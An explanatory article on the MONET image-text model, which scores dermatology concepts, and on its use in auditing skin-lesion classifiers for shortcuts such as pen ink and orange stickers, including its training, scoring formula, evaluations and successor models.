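# The MONET image–text model and transparent dermatology AI

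## Why skin-image classifiers are hard to inspect

MONET (Medical Concept Retriever) is an AI model that scores pictures of skin for features a physician can name. Given a photograph and the word "ulcer", it returns a number for how strongly the two match. Su-In Lee's group at the University of Washington built the model with dermatologists at Stanford University. They posted a preprint in June 2023, and *Nature Medicine* published the finished paper, *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model* (Kim, Gadgil and colleagues, 2024), in April 2024. Chanwoo Kim, a doctoral student in Lee's group, was the lead author. Lee and Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist and data scientist, were the senior authors.

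MONET is a foundation model, meaning a model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks without retraining it for each. Most medical foundation models are designed for diagnosis. Kim's team wanted one that would make existing medical AI easier to understand, as Kim explained in *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems*, a news article from the Allen School, the university's computer science school. MONET scores features called concepts, such as "ulcer", "blue" and "purple pen marking".

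### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The AI that most needs explaining in dermatology is the skin-lesion classifier. This program, usually a neural network, takes a picture of a mole or other spot and returns a score for how likely the spot is to be malignant. If the score is above a set threshold, the program reports a probable cancer. Some classifiers use clinical images, which are ordinary photographs of skin. Others use dermoscopic images, which a doctor takes through a dermoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers.

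To build a classifier, developers collect thousands of pictures with known diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its outputs fit those diagnoses. Nobody writes down the rules it follows. The network can use any feature that helps separate malignant pictures from benign ones, even if that feature has nothing to do with cancer.

A skin-image classifier can learn a shortcut by relying on a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but has no medical basis. The standard example is purple ink. Doctors often mark a lesion with a surgical pen before a biopsy, and they biopsy the lesions that worry them. Ink can therefore appear more often in pictures of melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, than in pictures of harmless moles, and a classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of melanoma.

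*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (*JAMA Dermatology*, 2019) measured how much ink on the skin can impair a classifier. The researchers tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) first without ink and then with it. Without ink, the network's sensitivity, the share of melanomas it flagged, was 95.7%, and its specificity, the share of benign moles it cleared, was 84.1%. With ink, sensitivity rose to 100%, but specificity fell to 45.8%, as false alarms increased from 17 moles to 58. When the researchers cropped the inked pictures down to the lesion, false alarms fell to three. They suspected that melanoma pictures in the training data were more likely to include markings than pictures of benign moles.

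The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual headline figure for a classifier, fell only slightly, from 0.969 to 0.922. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases. Every lesion in the inked set had ink, and scores rose for melanomas and moles alike, so most melanomas still ranked above most moles even though dozens of moles crossed the threshold.

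Ordinary testing can miss a shortcut. Developers often test a classifier on pictures held back from the same collection they trained it on. If ink goes with melanoma in that collection, a classifier that relies on ink will also do well on the test, and the problem will appear only in a clinic that uses ink differently. There is also no dependable way to remove such shortcuts. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, cite a study of seven visual artefacts in which existing correction techniques failed to rid skin-lesion classifiers of them.

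### What a saliency map leaves out

The common way to inspect an image classifier is with a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture to mark the regions that most influenced the output. The simplest kind colours each pixel according to how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. In the ink experiment, saliency maps linked the false alarms to the blue markings. This worked because ink sits in one place and is easy to recognise once highlighted.

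Most of the features that matter in a skin image are hard to identify from a saliency map. If the map highlights a mole, a dermatologist can be reassured that the classifier used the mole, but still doesn't know which of its features affected the output. The classifier may have responded to how dark the mole is, the number of colours in it, an irregular pigment network or a bluish-white veil. These features occupy the same pixels, so the map looks much the same for all of them. A colour cast is even harder to identify. If warm lighting turns the whole photograph slightly pink and this shifts the output, there is no particular region to highlight.

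Lee argued in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that saliency maps are enough for many uses, but that dermatology deals in attributes that overlap and show up as texture and tone. In a post about their paper, *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, Kim and colleagues therefore called for methods that turn pixels into clinical concepts such as "darker pigmentation". A more basic concern is that some kinds of saliency map stay the same when researchers replace the model's learned weights with random ones, as Rahman and colleagues note, and such maps can hardly explain what the model learned.

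### Asking dermatologists what changed

Before MONET, Lee's group tried a different approach with several of the same people. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues posted the work as a preprint in May 2023, titled *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The details here follow the preprint.

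The team audited five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model whose makers had reported accuracy comparable to that of dermatologists. ModelDerm 2018 is an academic model, and a later version received approval in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition.

The team used images from three public collections, which the work on MONET also uses. The table gives skin tones on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

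| Collection | Pictures | Basis of the diagnoses | Skin tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC (International Skin Imaging Collaboration) | More than 70,000 dermoscopic images from many sources | Biopsy or repeat imaging for 83% of the 20,260 images in the audit | Mostly light |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Roughly 17,000 clinical images from two online atlases | No biopsy confirmation; some errors likely | Varied, with fewer dark tones |
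| DDI (Diverse Dermatology Images) | 656 clinical images from Stanford clinics | Biopsy for every image | 208 images of types I–II, 241 of III–IV, 207 of V–VI |

DDI is the smallest and hardest of the datasets. Its images became public after the team had obtained the five classifiers, so none of the five can have trained on them. None performed satisfactorily on DDI. This may be partly because it contains difficult lesions, since easy ones are less likely to need a biopsy.

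The audit used counterfactual images, which are real pictures that a second AI model has altered to change the classifier's output. From each original, the team generated one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The classifier responds to whatever differs between the two.

Getting usable pairs took some care. The team trained each image generator to meet three demands at once:

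- The altered picture has to look real, which a further network checks by trying to tell generated pictures from genuine ones.
- The classifier's output for the altered picture has to land on a chosen target.
- Running the altered picture back through the generator has to restore roughly the original, so that it still shows the same lesion.

An earlier version of the technique could also change features that made no difference to the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues revised the training to discourage this, because otherwise a difference between paired images would not prove that the feature affected the classifier. They needed ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two datasets, ISIC and Fitzpatrick17k. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

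Then two dermatologists went through the pairs independently, without knowing which image was which or which classifier it came from. For each pair they recorded which image looked more like melanoma and what differed between the two. Each dermatologist described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs. The team then grouped these phrases into a menu to speed up the rest, but still allowed free text.

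Many of the findings were sensible. Darker lesion pigmentation was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and it nearly always moved the prediction towards "malignant", as it would a doctor's. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on. More colours within a lesion also usually counted towards malignancy.

Other influences had little to do with the lesion. Hair on the surrounding skin tended to be associated with a benign prediction in dermoscopic images but could be associated with a malignant one in clinical images. Scanoma and ModelDerm were more likely to predict "benign" when the skin around the lesion had visible grooves. A pinker background made some classifiers more likely to predict "malignant" and others less likely.

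DeGrave and colleagues could directly test only the finding about pinkness, because software can change an image's colour without altering anything else. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 ISIC images. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's outputs towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, which matched the counterfactuals. The largest average shift was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different light bulb or camera setting might have a similar effect. A saliency map cannot show this kind of dependence on colour.

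The dermatologists also noticed that the malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, especially for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on light skin. The audit could not determine whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or dim lighting, because the generators may blend the two. Either would be worrying, since cameras tend to reproduce dark skin less accurately. The attribute counts are only a rough guide to how much each attribute affects the classifier, because they also depend on how common the attribute is in the images and how easily a dermatologist can spot it.

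This work took a lot of expert time. A dermatologist needed about half an hour to annotate twenty pairs. With 192 original pictures and five classifiers, there were 960 pairs, which works out to about 24 hours of annotation for each of the two dermatologists, plus the time they spent screening out images with visible flaws. A new classifier would need new generators and another round of annotation. That is feasible for a research project but hard to imagine as a routine check on every product update.

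According to Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no image-based AI model for dermatology as of February 2024, yet app stores already carried many. Daneshjou said there that consumers "really don't know what they're getting". ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reported on December 3 that, according to a study, AI apps for detecting skin cancer may be unreliable. An accuracy test can show that an app gets lesions wrong, but to fix the app, its developers also need to know which image features cause its errors.

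### The shortage of labelled concepts

Inspecting a classifier would be easier if every picture came with a list of the concepts visible in it. An auditor could then count whether ulcers appear more often in the classifier's mistakes than in its successes, or whether ink appears mostly in the malignant pictures. Dermatology ought to suit this approach because it already has a precise vocabulary. A plaque, for example, is a raised lesion more than a centimetre across but less than a centimetre high. If it is a centimetre or more high, it is called a nodule.

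The field lacks pictures labelled with those words. The best-known attempt to supply them is the *SkinCon* dataset (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). Two dermatologists drew up a list of 48 concepts from the standard clinical terms, and one dermatologist then marked which ones appeared in 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick17k and all 656 from DDI. The labels seem reliable. A second dermatologist reviewed 323 of the images and agreed with 97.6% of the annotations, and when others labelled 956 images from scratch, their labels matched SkinCon's 94% of the time.

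Daneshjou and colleagues also showed how such labels can help explain a classifier's mistakes. DeepDerm does little better than guessing on DDI, with an AUROC of 0.595 overall and 0.528 on the darkest skin. The team used the SkinCon labels to calculate which concepts would have reversed a wrong prediction. DeepDerm would have been more likely to classify one cancer it had labeled benign as malignant if the picture had shown ulceration or telangiectasias (small visible blood vessels), both of which doctors associate with skin cancer.

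But SkinCon's 3,886 images are too few to cover 48 concepts well. In the Fitzpatrick17k part, only 22 concepts appear in 50 or more images. Both of SkinCon's sources contain only clinical images, so it has no labels for dermoscopic images, the type that makes up ISIC. Older dermoscopy datasets are small, with 1,011 images in derm7pt and 200 in PH2, and each labels only seven features, all chosen for melanoma. Labelling ISIC's 70,000 images by hand for dozens of concepts would take more dermatologists' time than anyone is likely to pay for. The list of concepts would also have to be complete from the start, because adding one later means going through all the images again.

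Medical books and journals are full of skin pictures that experts have already described in captions. By the time Lee's group took up the problem, CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had already learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text on the web. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. The training method, contrastive learning, pulls the embeddings of a picture and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Afterwards a user can type a phrase and measure how close its embedding is to that of any picture, even if nobody ever labelled a picture with that phrase. Doing a task without training examples labelled for it is called zero-shot use. CLIP's training was not specific to dermatology,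 so Kim and colleagues built MONET by training CLIP further on 105,550 skin images and their accompanying text.

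## How MONET learns and scores medical concepts

About half of MONET's training images came from journal articles and the rest from medical textbooks. The figures on how Kim and colleagues built and first tested the model come from their June 2023 preprint.

### Captions from journals and textbooks

For the journal half, the team searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, using a few general terms such as "melanoma", 114 disease names from Fitzpatrick17k and SkinCon's 48 concepts. The search found 496,510 articles containing 3,172,490 figures, far too many to sort one at a time. Nearly all the figures were images such as graphs, diagrams, X-rays and microscope slides.

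So the team sorted the figures in bulk. An image network trained on everyday photographs turned each figure into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then grouped figures that looked alike, first into 20 clusters and then into 20 smaller ones within each. The researchers looked at 50 samples from each of the 400 clusters and threw out those unrelated to dermatology. After three rounds they had 50,265 images, less than 2% of the figures they started with. Because they judged whole clusters from samples, some unrelated images probably remain.

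The other half came from 55 textbooks. These held 104,223 images, of which 55,285 survived the same filtering.

Matching images to captions was easy for the articles, which come as structured files that label each figure's caption. The textbooks were PDFs, which have no such labels, so the team used software that extracts every image and block of text along with its position on the page. They kept text that began with a word like "Fig", discarded text in the wrong font or size, and matched each image to the nearest remaining block on the side where that book prints its captions. They had to adjust these rules for each book.

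This gave MONET a wide vocabulary without anyone labelling a picture, but captions are imprecise labels. An author writes a caption to make a point about a disease, and rarely lists everything visible or mentions what is absent, so a photograph showing hair may well have a caption that doesn't mention it. The search terms also included SkinCon's concepts, which steered the collection towards the vocabulary of the later test, although the training used none of SkinCon's labels.

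### Training on matched and mismatched pairs

MONET has the same design as the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, and its training started from that version's weights. The model card, *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, lists 428 million parameters. The image encoder takes a picture shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and the text encoder takes up to 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each produces an embedding of 768 numbers. If a caption was too long, the team kept the first half of its sentences and halved it again if necessary, so the model wasn't trained on details at the end of long captions.

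The training compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Training works through the data in batches, and the team found that the benefit of larger batches levelled off at 512 pairs. With a batch of that size, the model compares each image with all 512 captions, only one of which is its own. If s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

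loss(i) = −log [ e^(λ·s(i, i)) / Σⱼ e^(λ·s(i, j)) ]

The fraction in the brackets is a softmax, which turns the 512 similarities into shares that add up to 1. The loss is low when the image's own caption has a share close to 1. The scale factor λ controls how sharply the softmax separates similar values, and training adjusts it along with the model's other parameters. The same calculation is repeated from each caption to all the images, and training reduces both losses together. CLIP also used this combined loss, called "symmetric cross-entropy".

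If two pictures in a batch both show psoriasis, the loss pushes each one away from the other's caption, even though that caption may describe it well. Over many batches, the model should still learn which visual features go with which terms, because pictures of ulcers, for example, repeatedly appear with captions that mention ulcers.

Because the team had no large set of concept labels to tune against, they chose the batch size and learning rate that gave the lowest loss on a held-out part of the image–caption data. They then trained on all 105,550 pairs for ten epochs, or complete passes, which took 1 hour and 40 minutes on six Nvidia A40 graphics cards. Each image generator in DeGrave and colleagues' audit had needed at least a week on one card. MONET's training was short because it started from CLIP, and most of the learning had already happened when CLIP was trained.

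### The concept presence score

MONET scores a picture for "ulcer" by comparing it with a concept prompt, such as "This is skin image of ulcer", and a reference prompt, which is the same sentence without the concept. The reference is needed because any skin picture will be somewhat similar to any sentence about a skin image.

Let a be the picture's cosine similarity to the concept prompt and b its similarity to the reference prompt. The concept presence score is a softmax over the two:

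score = e^(λa) / (e^(λa) + e^(λb)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(a − b)))

Here λ is the scale factor from training. The table works through some invented similarities with λ set to 100.

| Similarity to concept prompt (a) | Similarity to reference prompt (b) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

The team averaged over several wordings, using three sentence templates for clinical images and two for dermoscopic ones ("This is dermoscopy of…" and "This is dermatoscopy of…"). When a concept had several names, they averaged the similarities for all of them.

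The score isn't a calibrated probability, although it looks like one. Nothing in the method ensures that about 98% of the pictures scoring 0.98 for "ulcer" really have an ulcer. The formula depends only on the gap between a and b, and b measures similarity to an unfinished sentence, not evidence that there is no ulcer. A score of 0.5 means only that adding the word "ulcer" didn't change how well the sentence matched the picture. The scale factor, λ, comes from matching captions to images, yet it determines how extreme the scores are. With λ at 10, the picture in the first row would score 0.60.

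The typical gap can also differ between concepts, since some words are closer to skin pictures in general. Ranking pictures by their scores for one concept therefore makes sense, but a score of 0.9 for "blue" and 0.7 for "ulcer" doesn't show that a picture is more clearly blue than ulcerated. Turning the scores into real probabilities would require a set of labelled pictures for each concept, which dermatology lacks.

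### The test against SkinCon

The main numerical test used SkinCon's labels. Kim's team first removed near-duplicates, poor-quality images, and photographs that showed anything besides a lesion and the skin around it, such as clothing, fingers or ears. That left 1,645 labelled images, 1,009 from Fitzpatrick17k and 636 from DDI. These images are therefore cleaner than ordinary clinic photographs. The team then dropped the rarer concepts, those with fewer than 30 positive examples, which left 21 of the 48.

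The researchers compared MONET with the original CLIP, scored in the same way, and with ResNet-50, a standard image network that they trained on SkinCon's labels one concept at a time. MONET's mean AUROC across the 21 concepts was 0.766, and its AUROC exceeded 0.7 on 19 of them. CLIP exceeded 0.7 on 9 and ResNet-50 on 11. The preprint's text gives the same mean, 0.692, for both CLIP and ResNet-50. That may be a coincidence or a copying error, but the differing counts show that their results were not identical.

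The comparison with CLIP is easier to interpret than the one with ResNet-50. MONET and CLIP share a design and a scoring method, so MONET's improvement should come from the dermatology captions. ResNet-50 had only about 1,050 training images after the team set aside others for testing and validation, and for the rarest concepts fewer than 20 of the training images would have been positive. The result shows that captions can beat a small set of expert labels, but they might not beat a large set or a stronger network trained on the same labels.

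Kim and colleagues seem to have softened their claim. In the preprint's abstract, they described MONET as "outperforming" supervised models, which are trained on labelled examples. In the README file on their GitHub code page (suinleelab), they cited the *Nature Medicine* paper and wrote that MONET annotates concepts "competitively with" supervised models, specifying that those models were built on clinical images. The model card has the same wording. The later wording fits the evidence better, and it also fits a second test in the preprint, in which MONET scored images for disease names instead of concepts and performed about as well as supervised networks.

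MONET's AUROC of 0.766 means that, given one picture that shows a concept and one that doesn't, it ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. This makes it too unreliable for labelling a single patient's photograph. It can still be useful for comparing large groups of pictures, where random errors tend to cancel out, provided the errors don't differ systematically between the groups.

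### What the dermatologists checked

The abstract's phrase "verified by board-certified dermatologists" refers to a narrower check than the SkinCon test. The team ranked 4,960 clinical and 71,242 dermoscopic images by their scores for a concept and examined the top-ranked ones. Two board-certified dermatologists confirmed, for example, that the top images for "erythema" in both collections showed red skin. The top dermoscopic images for "blue" showed dark blue lesions with pigment deep in the skin. The preprint also displays the top 30 clinical images for bullae (large blisters), pustules, ulcers and xerosis (dry, scaly skin).

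In the ISIC images, MONET also picked out things unrelated to disease, such as purple pen marks, orange stickers, nails, hair and the dark border that some dermoscopes leave around a picture. Kim and colleagues point out that most studies don't check how such artefacts affect their models, because their datasets don't label them. Automatic scores would make that check much easier.

But looking at the top 30 of 71,242 images only tests whether the highest scores are right, not how many ulcers or pen marks MONET missed further down the list. The preprint had no other check on concept scoring for dermoscopic images, because SkinCon covers only clinical images.

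### Results by skin tone

Classifiers for skin disease often do worse on dark skin, so Kim and colleagues repeated the SkinCon test for three groups of Fitzpatrick skin types: 717 images of types I–II, 607 of types III–IV and 283 of types V–VI. They concluded that MONET performed evenly across the groups and suggested that training on many different sources may help.

The result is encouraging, but the darkest group is small. A concept that barely met the cut-off of 30 positive examples would have about five in that group if they were spread evenly. An AUROC based on five positives can change a lot when one picture moves in the ranking, so a moderate gap for a single concept could easily go unnoticed.

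The team could not run the test on dermoscopic images because they knew of no public dermoscopy dataset with diverse skin tones. Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026), in *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, have since estimated how rare dark skin is in two large public collections. They trained neural networks on images of 64 people whose skin type an expert had recorded in person and whose skin colour researchers had measured with a colorimeter. Using these networks, they estimated that types V and VI, the darkest, made up 0.9% of the 33,126 images in ISIC 2020 and 0.6% of the 5,240 lesions in the newer MILK10k.

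These shares are estimates from a network that predicts skin type fairly roughly. Its predictions were within one type of the expert's label about 85% of the time and were too light for type VI skin by an average of 0.85 of a type, so the true shares could be somewhat higher. Estimates from a second network, which predicts skin colour on a continuous scale, matched the colorimeter much more closely and also showed virtually no very dark skin in either collection. The 64 people in the training set are balanced by skin tone, but they all come from one centre and all their lesions are benign. It is therefore unclear how well MONET scores dermoscopic images of dark skin.

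### Newer models for scoring concepts

Several groups have since trained similar models on far more data. For *Derm1M*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,029,761 image–text pairs from YouTube teaching videos, journal articles, medical forums and other sources. The pairs include 403,563 different images, about four times MONET's total, and each image appears with two or three versions of its text. The team used the data to train a family of CLIP-like models called DermLIP.

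On 32 of SkinCon's concepts, a DermLIP model's AUROC was 2.3 percentage points higher than MONET's. On the melanoma features in derm7pt, the two were nearly equal, at 0.688 for DermLIP and 0.689 for MONET. The preprint did not report this figure for dermoscopic images, and it is lower than MONET's result on clinical images. Yan and colleagues also compared the models' ten top-ranked ISIC images for each of several artefacts. MONET had trouble with faint rulers and did worse than DermLIP on nails. Ten images per artefact is a small sample, but a check of only the most obvious cases would miss objects like faint rulers.

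DermLIP's lead is much larger when the task is to name the disease. Averaged over four datasets, the same DermLIP model was right 56% of the time without task-specific training, against 40% for MONET. So four times as many images helped a great deal with diagnosis but only slightly with concepts. The text paired with the images may explain the difference. Marini, Liang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* that Derm1M's descriptions tend to name the type of lesion without describing its characteristics. Only 222,635 of its images have text built around visual concepts. If this explanation is right, better descriptions would improve concept scoring more than additional images would.

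Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained DermFM-Zero first on 3 million images without text and then on 1 million image–text pairs. They compared how well it, MONET and CLIP retrieve images of dermoscopic features, scoring each model by the share of its top 50 images that show the feature. For streaks, which are dark lines at the edge of a lesion, DermFM-Zero scored 0.64, MONET 0.58 and CLIP 0.22. For pigment network, a mesh of brown lines, the scores were 0.94, 0.80 and 0.52. DermFM-Zero therefore found three more correct images than MONET for streaks and seven more for pigment network. MONET is no longer the best model for this task, but its scores are much closer to DermFM-Zero's than to those of CLIP, the model it was built from.

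Nie, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*, trained a model called ConceptCLIP on 23 million sets of image, caption and medical concepts. They used it to annotate concepts in pathology slides, breast ultrasound and chest CT scans as well as skin images. ConceptCLIP also learns to match concepts to regions of an image, whereas MONET's score compares the text with one embedding of the whole image. Concept annotation got worse when the researchers switched off the regional matching, which suggests that a whole-image score loses some information about small or local features.

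### MONET scores in a public dataset

The clearest sign of MONET's adoption is MILK10k, which contains 10,480 images of 5,240 lesions, with one clinical and one dermoscopic image of each. *MILK10k* (2025) describes the collection, which came from five centres and has a diagnosis based on biopsy or excision for 95.7% of the lesions. ISIC distributes it with MONET scores for every image, covering seven groups of terms:

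- ulceration and crust
- hair
- blood vessels
- erythema
- pigmentation
- gel, water drops and dermoscopy liquid
- skin markings and pen ink

ISIC also uses the dataset in a public competition, the *MILK10k Benchmark*, in which entrants build classifiers that sort lesions into 11 diagnostic categories. The organisers test each classifier on another 479 lesions whose diagnoses they keep secret. Entrants may use the MONET scores as inputs, along with the images and details such as the patient's age and skin tone.

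ISIC calls the scores "probabilities", but the formula doesn't support that label. This should matter little when the scores are inputs to a classifier, because the classifier learns how much weight to give each one. But a researcher who reads 0.9 for "ulceration, crust" as a 90% chance of an ulcer could be badly misled.

Developers can use the pen ink score to find inked pictures and check whether their classifier treats them differently. But if they include the score among the classifier's inputs, the classifier can use ink as a shortcut. The competition may not expose this problem, because the secret test lesions come from the same sources as the training lesions.

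## Using concepts to audit datasets and classifiers

A developer can look for shortcuts such as pen ink before training a classifier by finding which concepts distinguish the malignant pictures in a dataset from the benign ones. Kim and colleagues devised a method for this called concept differential analysis. They also built it into a second method, MA-MONET ("model auditing with MONET"), which identifies concepts associated with a trained classifier's errors. The figures on both methods come from their preprint, and the group's GitHub page, suinleelab, has a worked notebook for each.

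### Comparing two sets of images

Concept differential analysis takes two sets of images and a list of concepts, and gives each concept a score:

1. Compute MONET's embedding of every image and scale each embedding to length 1.
2. Average the embeddings within each set.
3. Subtract one average from the other.
4. Take the dot product of the result with the embedding of each concept's prompt, also scaled to length 1. (To get a dot product, multiply the matching numbers and add up the results.)

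Suppose each image's embedding has only two numbers, though real embeddings are far longer. The malignant set contains images at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the benign set contains images at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The averages are (0.7, 0.7) for the malignant set and (0.9, 0.3) for the benign set. Subtracting the benign average from the malignant average gives (−0.2, 0.4).

| Concept | Embedding (invented) | Score | Meaning |
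|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer | (0, 1) | 0.40 | More present in the malignant set |
| Hair | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | Little difference |
| Orange sticker | (1, 0) | −0.20 | More present in the benign set |

The dot product of two embeddings of length 1 is their cosine similarity, so the score is the malignant images' average similarity to the prompt minus the benign images' average. For "ulcer", these averages are 0.7 and 0.3.

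This means the score mixes how common a concept is with how strongly it shows, so a few dramatic ulcers can count as much as many faint ones. The method also leaves out the reference prompt that the concept presence score uses. Including it would shift every concept's score by the same amount, which would move the zero point but keep the concepts in the same order. Without it, if malignant pictures were slightly closer to any sentence about skin, every concept would lean towards malignant.

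Kim and colleagues tested the method on image sets whose differences they already knew. For each of the 21 SkinCon concepts with enough examples, they drew one set of 100 images that mostly had the concept and another set of 100 that mostly lacked it. They used four noise levels: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. At 0, every image in the first set had the concept and none in the second did. At 0.1, the shares were 90% and 10%, and at 0.4 they were 60% and 40%. They repeated each combination 20 times, for a total of 1,680 comparisons. The preprint shows the results in a chart, but its text gives no overall success rate. The test covered only clinical images, while the method was mainly used on dermoscopic ones.

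### What separates malignant from benign in ISIC

For that audit, the team split the ISIC collection into 10,091 malignant and 61,151 benign images. They scored SkinCon's 48 concepts and eight others, including purple ink, gel, hair, orange stickers and red colouring.

The five concepts most associated with malignant lesions were ulcer, erosion, warty, pinkish colouring and blue colouring. The association with ulcers and erosions makes medical sense because both are common in skin cancers. Purple ink, the standard example of a shortcut, was not in the top five. The five concepts most associated with benign lesions were orange sticker, hypopigmentation, salmon colour, xerosis and hyperpigmentation.

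Parts of the list are hard to interpret. Hypopigmentation and hyperpigmentation mean unusually light and unusually dark skin, yet both were associated more with benign images. A large benign set may contain many examples of both. MONET could also be responding to something the two terms share, such as the kind of picture often captioned with the word "pigmentation".

Dermatologists use orange stickers to mark lesions. Kim says in the Allen School article that the stickers often appear in pictures of children, whose lesions tend to be benign. A classifier trained on ISIC could learn to associate stickers with benign lesions, and then miss a melanoma in an adult whose doctor had used one.

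Other researchers have found the same pattern and shown that it can cause harm. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* uses ISIC data in which about half the benign images show a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers tested their classifier by digitally replacing patches with skin and inserting patches into images of malignant lesions.

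*S²COPE* (2026) measures the effect in a small classifier built on a frozen vision–language model. When the researchers inserted a patch into malignant images that the classifier had labelled correctly, it misclassified 74.9% of them. Filtering images with patches out of the training data and retraining the classifier lowered the rate to 59.9%. The filter caught 83.4% of the images with artefacts. An audit can evidently find a real hazard, but removing most of the affected images did not make this classifier safe.

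### Redness in Vienna and Barcelona

ISIC pools images from many institutions, so Kim and colleagues could also check whether a concept is related to malignancy in the same way at different institutions. They ran concept differential analysis separately on the two largest groups of images, from the Medical University of Vienna (1,824 malignant and 8,049 benign) and the Hospital Clínic de Barcelona (6,097 malignant and 6,205 benign), and looked for the concepts whose scores differed most between the two.

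Redness was associated with malignant lesions in Barcelona and benign ones in Vienna, so if a classifier learned to use redness in one city, it would tie redness to the wrong diagnosis in the other. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* presents such differences between sources as crucial for judging whether a classifier will work at a new site.

To support this, the team ranked each hospital's images by redness. Among both the 500 reddest and the 1,000 reddest, most of Vienna's images were benign and most of Barcelona's were malignant. This evidence is weaker than it looks because only 18% of all the Vienna images are malignant, so 500 picked at random would also be mostly benign. In Barcelona, about half of all the images are malignant. The concept scores are better evidence because they compare malignant with benign images within each hospital, so they don't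 depend on how many there are of each.

Neither check can show why redness differs. The cause might be inflamed skin, a different mix of diseases, or lighting and camera settings. But a classifier can use redness in its predictions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examined the internal components of a melanoma classifier and found one that encoded red skin. The classifier relied on it strongly when predicting "other" instead of melanoma, which is the direction seen in Vienna.

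Researchers can also use concept scores to choose images for testing an existing model. Chu, Oh and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Foundation Models for Skin Lesion Segmentation*, studied models that trace the outline of a lesion. For attributes such as "blue" and "gel", they used MONET to score every dermoscopic image and kept the 200 with the highest scores. The mean score of these images was 0.949 for "blue" but only 0.671 for "gel". Scores for different concepts aren't strictly comparable, but the lower mean is a reason to check the "gel" images by eye before treating them all as showing gel. Picking the top 200 also favours obvious cases, so a model's results on them may not hold for fainter ones.

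### Tracing errors with MA-MONET

Testing on chosen images works only if the auditor already suspects a concept. MA-MONET starts from the classifier's mistakes instead:

1. Sort the test images into clusters that look alike, using features from a network trained on everyday photographs.
2. Measure the classifier's accuracy in each cluster, and call a cluster weak if its accuracy is below the overall figure.
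3. For each weak cluster, find the most similar cluster with above-average accuracy.
4. Run concept differential analysis on the two clusters, drop any concept with a presence score below 0.5 in the weak one, and rank the rest.

Comparing similar clusters is meant to reduce irrelevant differences. If two groups of pictures look much the same but the classifier fails on only one, the few concepts that differ are plausible causes. The definition of a "weak" cluster is loose, though. About 20 of the 40 clusters in the team's benchmark qualified, and some clusters will fall below average by chance.

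For the benchmark, Kim and colleagues trained each classifier on 500 malignant images that all had a certain concept, such as crust, and 500 benign images that all lacked it, so the classifier could use the concept as a shortcut. Then they tested it on images with the pattern reversed. They ran 20 trials for each of five concepts (crust, hyperpigmentation, plaque, erythema and papule), 100 in total. The classifiers' mean AUROC fell from 0.779 on validation images to 0.458 on the reversed ones, slightly worse than guessing, so they had clearly learned something misleading. The team then checked whether MA-MONET listed the planted concept, and repeated the check with CLIP in place of MONET.

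| Model used to name concepts | Found in top 1 | Found in top 2 | Found in top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONET | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The rule for success was lenient. A trial succeeded if a correct concept appeared near the top of the list for any weak cluster, and there were about 20 such lists. Trials also usually had more than one correct concept, with an average of two. For example, when the team planted "papule" among the malignant images, "plaque" became more common among the benign ones, so they accepted either.

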